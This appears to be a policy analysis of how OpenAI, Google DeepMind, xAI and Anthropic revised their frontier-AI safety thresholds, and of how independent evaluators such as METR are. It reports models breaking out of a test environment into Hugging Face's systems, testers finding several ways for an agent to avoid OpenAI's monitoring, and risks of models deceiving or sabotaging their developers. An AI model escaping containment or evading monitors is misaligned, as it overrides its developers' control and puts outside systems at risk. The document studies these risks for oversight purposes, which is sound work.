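Under a less noticed part of the framework, which has fewer conditions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's conduct could therefore affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards. However, when OpenAI approved Astra for release in September 2026, it publicly defended the decision by describing its own safeguards, not a rival's lack of them.

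### Google's harder test

Google DeepMind changed both its cyberattack threshold and the test used for it before releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Under the February 2025 wording, a model crossed the threshold if it helped enough with serious attacks to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Since September 2025, a model crosses it if it helps enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Whether a model crosses the new threshold can depend on how many criminals would use it, so one that only halved the cost of attacks might cross it while a less widely used one that made them ten times cheaper might not.

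Watchorn and Frederiksen report that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the old set but none of the 13 challenges in the new set. Earlier Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the same 12. They argue that Gemini 3 Pro may have reached the old threshold but not the new one, without having become any safer.

Google had a good reason to write new challenges, since a test can't measure further progress once a model has solved nearly all of it. But a test on which the model scores zero isn't very informative either. Neither score shows how much the model would reduce attackers' costs or how much harm would follow. The dangerous level of capability could lie anywhere between the difficulty of the two sets, and Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro was below it. Google did report results from both sets, which let critics notice the gap.

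### Should GPT-5.3-Codex have triggered more safeguards?

Developers can also loosen a rule by reinterpreting it, but OpenAI made a cautious decision when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. For the first time, it treated a model as High for cyberattacks. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model had passed all three of OpenAI's tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and complete attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considers passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for High, so it could have asked for more proof. It applied the High safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

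OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability, including protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection. It argued that OpenAI had broken both the framework and California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

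In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by calling its own wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only if a High model also had long-range autonomy, its term for the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It had set out this reading of the wording in the system card that it published with the model.

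The framework's wording partly supports OpenAI. Its entry on cybersecurity mentions long-range autonomy, and a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage. But this is in the description of the risk, and the list of required safeguards doesn't include autonomy as a condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the requirement was clear. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's work, Adler and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought so too.

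OpenAI's reply is also inconsistent about the burden of proof. OpenAI assumed the model might be dangerous at hacking because it couldn't rule that out, yet assumed the model lacked autonomy because it hadn't seen evidence of it. OpenAI admits it had no robust test for autonomy. US government testers had found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't prove the model could carry out a whole attack without human direction, which is closer to OpenAI's definition of autonomy. But if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would probably have had to add the safeguards even on its own reading.

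Under the framework, OpenAI can argue in a formal safeguards report, for example, that a model is safe from misalignment because it isn't capable of acting autonomously. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring OpenAI to make that case and have its Safety Advisory Group assess it, while OpenAI read it as allowing the company to go ahead unless its tests showed autonomy. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on internal risks.

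California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate framework for SB 53, so a similar breach today might break a voluntary promise without violating the law's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks.

Numerical thresholds can also lead to arguments about which models they cover. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

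Gallagher also describes a dispute about when a developer must test again. Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. In February 2026, it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a set of reasoning puzzles, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said that it had done additional ones. The puzzles don't measure danger, but such a large increase seems clearly material.

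### Astra and the Critical level

The argument over autonomy resumed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026), Calvin and two other critics said the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

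A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The break-in fits this description better, although one could dispute how novel the attack was or how well defended Hugging Face was. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

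OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, said that the company had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High. The company had concluded only the previous night that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might be Critical. Publishing that finding within a day suggests that the company was not trying to hide it.

In February, OpenAI applied the safeguards for a High model because it could not rule out High. In August, it could not rule out Critical, but it paused only some of the work and continued Astra work that met the new security requirements. The partial pause may still have complied with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" the necessary standards. A developer could meet that condition quickly by writing the standards down.

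OpenAI held some work back for weeks. It restarted its largest paused training run on August 28, after putting new safety requirements in place and four days before it formally declared Astra Critical.

The September finding used the 2025 definition of Critical unchanged, so OpenAI didn't move the threshold to avoid crossing it, although announcing a rewrite of the framework just as a model reached its top level looks suspicious. OpenAI also made demanding changes to its safeguards. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false.

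These changes were a response to a specific failure. Constantin reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. By November, OpenAI was training its models without an internet connection. 日本時事新聞 reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

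Critical is the highest level in the 2025 framework, so a much more capable successor to Astra couldn't cross another threshold for cyberattacks. Whether the rewrite favors OpenAI will depend partly on whether it adds a higher level and keeps the rule about halting development.

### Learning or self-interest?

Developers say they revise their policies because they have learned more. That must be partly true, since they wrote the early versions with little experience. But Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He was in a good position to notice the pressure, but people are poor judges of how pressure affects them, as the doctors who accepted trips from drug companies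 showed.

The tally can't separate the two explanations. Suppose that a developer that was only learning would loosen its rules in half of its changes, and a biased one in three-quarters. (Both figures are invented.) With nine looser changes and five stricter ones, the evidence favors bias by a factor of

(0.75 ÷ 0.5)⁹ × (0.25 ÷ 0.5)⁵ ≈ 1.2

which is almost nothing. Even that treats the changes as independent, although several came from the same document.

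Timing is only slightly more informative. At least four of the ten dates in the table fell on the day of a launch or in the two weeks before one. If a developer launched a model every 60 days, one would expect two or three of the ten to fall in that window by chance. Learning could also produce this clustering, because a company tests its model while preparing a launch and discovers then that a rule is unclear.

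Both explanations could be true of the same change. A company might learn a real lesson but look harder for lessons that make its next launch easier. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that its misalignment rule was ambiguous, but it is fair to wonder whether it would have noticed an ambiguity that made the rule too lenient.

Dated internal records would be better evidence. They could show whether Anthropic drafted the insider exclusion before it knew that Opus 4 might need ASL-3, which would suggest learning, or after it found that it couldn't defend against insiders by launch day, which would suggest self-interest. Records of rejected proposals would also help, because a developer that had turned down as many convenient changes as inconvenient ones would have a strong defense against the charge of self-interest.

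Developers could also apply the old and new rules to the same model and publish both results, as Google partly did with its two sets of challenges. Outsiders could then see whether a revision had changed the safeguards on an actual product. Experts with no stake in the company could judge the same evidence without knowing which rule was newer or which the developer preferred. If they usually chose the developer's new rule, learning would be a better explanation than self-interest, at least for the changes they examined.

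## What did the dispute over Anthropic's automated-research threshold show?

During 2026, the outside group METR saw much of Anthropic's private evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research, while Anthropic was rewriting the threshold that covers that danger. METR and Anthropic came to fairly similar views of the evidence. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, and that Anthropic's public report had understated how fast its research was moving.

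### Two ways to cross

Anthropic has a threshold for automated research because faster AI progress could bring every other danger sooner. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is crossed if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

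Doubling means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a developer in an ordinary year triples its computing and also triples what it gets out of each unit of computing, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would produce

9 × 9 = 81

so a developer moving at double speed would make an 81-fold gain in one year.

Making each researcher twice as productive wouldn't be nearly enough. If computing still only tripled, better methods would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3), which is three ordinary years of improvement in methods. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace without extra computing takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra, who works at METR but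 took no part in its investigation, estimates that researchers would have to be four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times as fast after some months as the easier ideas run out.

### Three wordings in five months

Anthropic has worded the test for faster progress three different ways since February. The table uses the same codes as the list of 18 policy changes.

| Version | In effect from | When progress counts as fast enough | Code |
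|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Feb. 24, 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | – |
| 3.1 | Apr. 2, 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | As in 3.1, and also at twice the fastest extended rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI | Looser |

Anthropic explained in April that the wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) could mean either twice as much progress or twice as much productivity per researcher, and that it had meant progress. That reading fits the original words better, but it makes the threshold much harder to reach.

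Anthropic said on its website that *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but the changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold. The changelog is closer to the truth. Version 3.1 added the replacement of all research staff as a separate way to cross the threshold. It also changed the baseline from a real period, 2018 to 2024, to a hypothetical present in which AI contributes little to research. Outsiders can study the old baseline but can't estimate the new one, because only Anthropic has the data.

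The July change affects cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that capability has never risen faster than 14 points a year for long without much help from AI. Growth in computing then slows, which would cut progress to 7 points a year, but AI tools keep it at 14. Progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, which could have met the threshold under version 3.1. It doesn't meet the threshold under version 3.4, because 14 points a year is no faster than before.

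Anthropic argues that in such a case one might expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. It says the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI ever faster. The argument is reasonable for that purpose, but a company whose models produce half of its progress has other problems, even at a steady pace. Anthropic later warned investors that people might lose sight of processes inside the company and find them hard to understand or control.

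Anthropic also raised the standard of proof. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but version 3.4 requires that this seem "likely". The stricter word and the second comparison can only make the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic had also promised to share complete Risk Reports with all regular staff, but in the same update it reduced this to at least 200 employees, citing security. The employees who see the complete reports are one of the few checks on what Anthropic leaves out of the public version.

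Version 3.4 took effect one week before July 15, the date of the models that METR's review covers. By then Anthropic probably had some idea how fast its research was going, so the timing looks convenient. But the company published the new wording with its reasons, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the change. It isn't public whether the July models would have crossed the threshold under the April wording.

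### A subjective judgment in February

Anthropic has judged whether its models crossed thresholds on softer evidence than these definitions might suggest. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold in its older policy, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

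Version 3.0 then had no entry-level threshold. A new threshold for sabotage served part of its purpose, but the only remaining threshold for automated research was much more distant. In the same document, Anthropic wrote that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

Anthropic's February Risk Report concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In arguing about full automation, the company overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

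METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR took Anthropic's planned corrections into account in its second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

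Other measures of productivity vary widely. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, if the code was as good and as concise as before, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Anthropic had also taken seriously an estimate that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely if it meant that everyone was doing everything four times as fast. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a factor of about 12.

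A company could choose among these figures to support almost any conclusion about researchers' productivity. None directly measures the rate of progress, which the threshold concerns.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models, so the tests could no longer measure how far a model was from the threshold. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

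In the public version, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". It also thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

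METR, which had read both versions, calculated that the private figures for one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's phrase was true, but it would also have been true of a factor of 1.2.

METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed what they called its "early warning threshold". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

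The review suggests that the public version made a close call look clearer than it was. It is poor evidence that Anthropic made the wrong determination in August, since most of the outsiders who saw the private evidence leaned the same way. One would expect a company with a conflict of interest to round a figure in the reassuring direction, but a single example can't show that Anthropic does this habitually.

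### How fast was Anthropic going?

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It compared the models' recent and earlier progress on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Since October 2025, the models had improved about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Its finding concerned well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to vaguer parts of research, such as deciding what to study. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the result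 as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

Someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably have reached a lower figure, because those models' scores fit a single large jump with Mythos and little change in pace before or after it. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation less plausible. Mowshowitz reports that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

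dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well. On this middle view, Anthropic had sped up considerably but was not yet sustaining double speed. The graph includes too few models to firmly distinguish the two explanations.

The differences between these estimates are larger than they look because gains compound. If a developer makes a ninefold gain in an ordinary year, it would make a gain of 9 to the power *r* in a year at *r* times the ordinary rate.

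| Speed compared with an ordinary year | Gain in one year | Where the speed comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | Anthropic's example |
| 1.3 | 17-fold | Low end of METR's range |
| 1.63 | 36-fold | dprkay's alternative |
| 1.97 | 76-fold | METR's calculation from the private August report |
| 2 | 81-fold | Anthropic's threshold |
| 3 | 729-fold | High end of METR's range |

These gains come from the policy's example, not from measurements of Anthropic's models. But they show how wide a range "less than a factor of 2" can cover, and how far METR's uncertainty extends on both sides of the threshold.

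The choice of baseline matters just as much. Under version 3.4, progress meets the threshold when it reaches double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. According to dprkay, the recent trend line on METR's graph rises about 29 points a year. That is double a hypothetical baseline of 14.5 points a year, but only 1.6 times a hypothetical baseline of 18.

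Anthropic was fairly confident in August that its speedup in 2025 came mostly from factors other than AI, although it thought AI had since become important in sustaining the faster pace. If those other factors were the main cause and the 2025 speedup lasted long enough, it could raise the rate that later progress has to double. If AI was the cause, the speedup would instead count toward crossing the threshold. Anthropic itself judges what caused the speedup, mostly from data that nobody else has.

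METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. This is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one, since details that speed up AI research could make a race between developers worse. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

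Cotra, who had seen only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is plausible for October, by which time METR's central estimate was about double, but less so for July, when most of the people who had seen the private data leaned toward thinking it had not.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had crossed the threshold. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, on October 26 and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Zinner compared the three versions.

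In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

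The day before that last filing, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model didn't seem close to replacing its research staff. The two documents are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing covers where Anthropic's research is heading, and the policy allows the company to count a doubling that it "expects" as well as one that it observes.

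Letting a warning rest on expectations makes sense. Benchmark scores appear only after researchers have built the models, so a company that waits for them will find out late. But the wording gives Anthropic a lot of freedom over when to announce a crossing, because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be or how far ahead it should look. In August, Anthropic's private central estimate was just under 2 and it thought AI was helping to sustain the faster pace, so it could arguably have expected a doubling then.

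Anthropic may have had good reasons to wait. It thought the August estimate was probably too high, and it might have received better forecasts by November. Outsiders can't check this, because METR says it couldn't describe forecasts for future models, and Anthropic didn't tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR's reports came out between the two November filings and may have influenced the determination, but the amendment of November 2 shows that Anthropic was already close to making it.

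The clearest statement about the threshold appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12. Anthropic had a stronger reason to be exact in a prospectus than in a voluntary safety report because investors can sue. That would explain why the statement appeared there, but the timing of the share offering is a simpler explanation.

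### What the crossing cost

Anthropic didn't have to stop anything when it announced that it had met the threshold. Its plan for this stage calls for ambitious security research and detailed logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching the logs for threats from both staff and models. The plan also calls for systematic tests for dangerous goals, and for internal testers who are better at getting around Anthropic's safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April.

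Anthropic recommends a standard for the whole industry that is much harder to meet, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. A developer should make a strong argument that even the most capable governments couldn't steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It should be able to show the same for malicious employees, including the chief executive. It should also be suspicious of its own evidence, because AI systems may have done much of the analysis.

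In November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of its rate of progress and future models, but judged that Mythos 5.2 had not. The policy requires external review only once a model has crossed the threshold, so the announcement may not trigger that requirement. Anthropic had nonetheless already given METR extensive access.

This is consistent with the idea that version 3.0 led to more honest threshold determinations by making honesty less burdensome for Anthropic. The company has acknowledged the danger and continued working. That is better than denying the danger, but it makes the admission weaker evidence that Anthropic would put safety before money.

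Anthropic also wants to cross this threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. The threshold is meant to detect the start of that process. An investor could therefore read the November announcement as good news, whereas a model's ability to help make a biological weapon gives investors no reason to buy shares. Anthropic's financial interests may favor declaring that this threshold has been crossed as well as denying it.

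Anthropic deserves credit for much of what is known about the case. It let METR interview staff, study internal data and publish a conclusion less flattering than Anthropic's own. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz approached the August report as a sceptic of such documents but was won over by how much new and sometimes alarming information the company had volunteered. Brinsa reports that in September chief executive Dario Amodei publicly named AI building the next generation of AI as a first concern and called on the industry to slow down.

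The public facts fit both a trusting and a less trusting account of Anthropic's conduct. In the trusting account, Anthropic corrected a vague definition, opened its records and declared a crossing before any released model had reached the threshold. The less trusting account is that it made the threshold harder to cross a week before an important assessment, gave the public the more reassuring half of a close estimate, and announced the crossing only once little depended on it. This second account requires Anthropic to have known in early July how close it was, which its internal drafts and estimates from that month could confirm or rule out.

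Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and the implications of having met the threshold, and that it would publish further reports. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2, version 3.4 was still in force.

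## How independent are the outside evaluators?

Much of what the public knows about how close Anthropic came to its automated-research threshold comes from METR, so METR's freedom to disagree with the company matters. METR takes no money from AI developers, and under terms announced in October 2026, Anthropic can't veto what METR's team inside the company publishes. But METR depends on developers for access, and some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work for them. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, which also earns money by helping businesses use Anthropic's models. None of these outside evaluators can set a threshold or overrule a decision about whether a model has reached one.

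### Who can review a Risk Report

Anthropic's policy sets rules for choosing the outsiders who formally review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, such as a relative, romantic partner or housemate. Reviewers also need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and must understand how tests can mislead, for example because a model behaves well only during testing. Anthropic consults its board on the choice, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

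On paper, Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are stricter than the Institute of Medicine's standards, which let a minority of a guideline panel have conflicts. But the rules have gaps. Anthropic wants to avoid reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies, so one that earned 90% of its revenue from them might still qualify. The rules don't count friendship as a close relationship, and they don't mention people who used to work at Anthropic or hope to work there.

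Reviewers who qualify see Anthropic's report with almost nothing removed. They judge its reasoning and whether Anthropic was right to redact parts of the public version. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

The review comes late, though. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report, so a review may appear more than a month after the decision it examines. FDA advisers can't bind the agency either, but they vote before it decides, so their advice is more likely to affect the outcome. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review done before the board's.

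### A review that depends on the answer

Anthropic must commission a formal review only if it has itself determined that a model is above the automated-research threshold and its report on that model is heavily redacted. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions are serious enough to require a review. The policy does not give the trust the power to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

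This is circular, because outside review is most valuable when a company may be wrong to say it hasn't crossed a threshold. METR examined Anthropic's close call in August 2026 because Anthropic allowed it to, although the rule didn't require a review.

The trust can request a review at any time, whatever Anthropic has concluded. However, the policy allows that review to be private, and the trustees have to suspect a problem before they request it. To spot one, they may depend on Anthropic's briefings and on employees who have read the complete report.

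### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. A METR team had started by October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would show the evidence to outsiders, who would publish their conclusions and reasons.

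Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They can see how Anthropic trains its models and how its safeguards operate, which they couldn't learn by testing a finished model from outside. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

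Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' internal design. It argues that design details are rarely needed to judge risk, and that a leak would be damaging because evaluators also work with other developers. If the details do matter, staff can share them with explicit approval. The six METR evaluators are also separated from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The separation is meant to protect Anthropic's secrets, but it may also help METR's independence, since those researchers have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

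Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what to share, and evaluators need its approval to publish anything. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can demand that they remove information in categories defined in advance. METR is in the top tier, which has the same publication rights as the middle tier and much deeper access.

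Anthropic can't block METR's analysis, but it has the final say on whether information falls into a category that can be redacted. METR can publicly object to a redaction and describe how much access it had, but it can't reveal the redacted information, so readers have to decide which of them to believe.

### How the terms have changed

METR's earlier reviews relied much more on what Anthropic chose to send. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts and other material from the company. For its first review of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR received five passages that the public didn't see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That material was enough for METR to find serious flaws in the argument, but METR couldn't look for evidence that Anthropic hadn't thought to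 include.

As recently as October 20, METR published a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic also had the right to redact any part of the work, though it made no redactions. After feedback from Anthropic, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved their methods, but they didn't change any conclusions.

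In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, but credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. They also urged the company to publish four pieces of information it had redacted. As 春夏冬 reports, the private version described past worrying behavior and how the monitoring had responded, which led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

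So the veto didn't prevent strong criticism, but a reviewer subject to one may soften a sentence before the company asks, and the public might never hear about a review that the company blocked. The terms were also weaker than those Anthropic's policy promises for formal reviews, which let reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential.

METR's November study of research acceleration had yet another set of terms. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

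Another organization, SecureBio, examines the risks covered by Anthropic's weapons thresholds. In July it published a trial review of the chemical and biological section of the February Risk Report. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic gave SecureBio the unredacted report and 110 extra pages and answered more than 70 questions over two months, but kept the right to block or redact the review. SecureBio agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very small but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe with known weapons. For new weapons, it accepted Anthropic's rating of low risk with considerable uncertainty. SecureBio is now reviewing the same section of the August report, and Anthropic is considering giving it more access afterward.

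### Who pays?

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. METR doesn't obviously need their money, since its *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon for its evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic is discussing trials of embedded evaluation that METR and other nonprofits, not Anthropic, would pay for.

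Accenture's position is very different. On September 18, Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator that would attack new models in tests, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That is about $200 million a year from each, so METR's $71 million would cover only about four months of one company's share.

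Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Paying an evaluator directly may be better than waiting for such funding, but for now Accenture's evaluators will be judging a client that could hire another firm instead.

Accenture also has a larger commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would train on Claude and that the two companies would form a business group around it. Amodei called the deal Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code, its programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was too dangerous to release, they could hurt their colleagues' sales. Anthropic bars organizations with a financial interest in the company from formally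 reviewing its Risk Reports. That rule would probably exclude Accenture, but it applies only to those reviews.

Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before its partnership with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working for both developers might make Accenture less inclined to favor one of them, as with FDA advisers who had ties to rival companies, but both clients could benefit from lenient safety judgments.

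Anthropic says its other evaluators have less information and narrower publication rights than METR for now. The evaluator it pays is therefore less free to publish than METR, which it doesn't pay.

### OpenAI and its evaluators

OpenAI also lets METR examine its work. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and later investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It then joined Redwood Research in a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. On October 22, METR reported that the testers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning when the test began.

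Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the investigator was examining a spouse's organization. The medical standards are a little broader, since they call for disclosure of planned activities as well as current ones.

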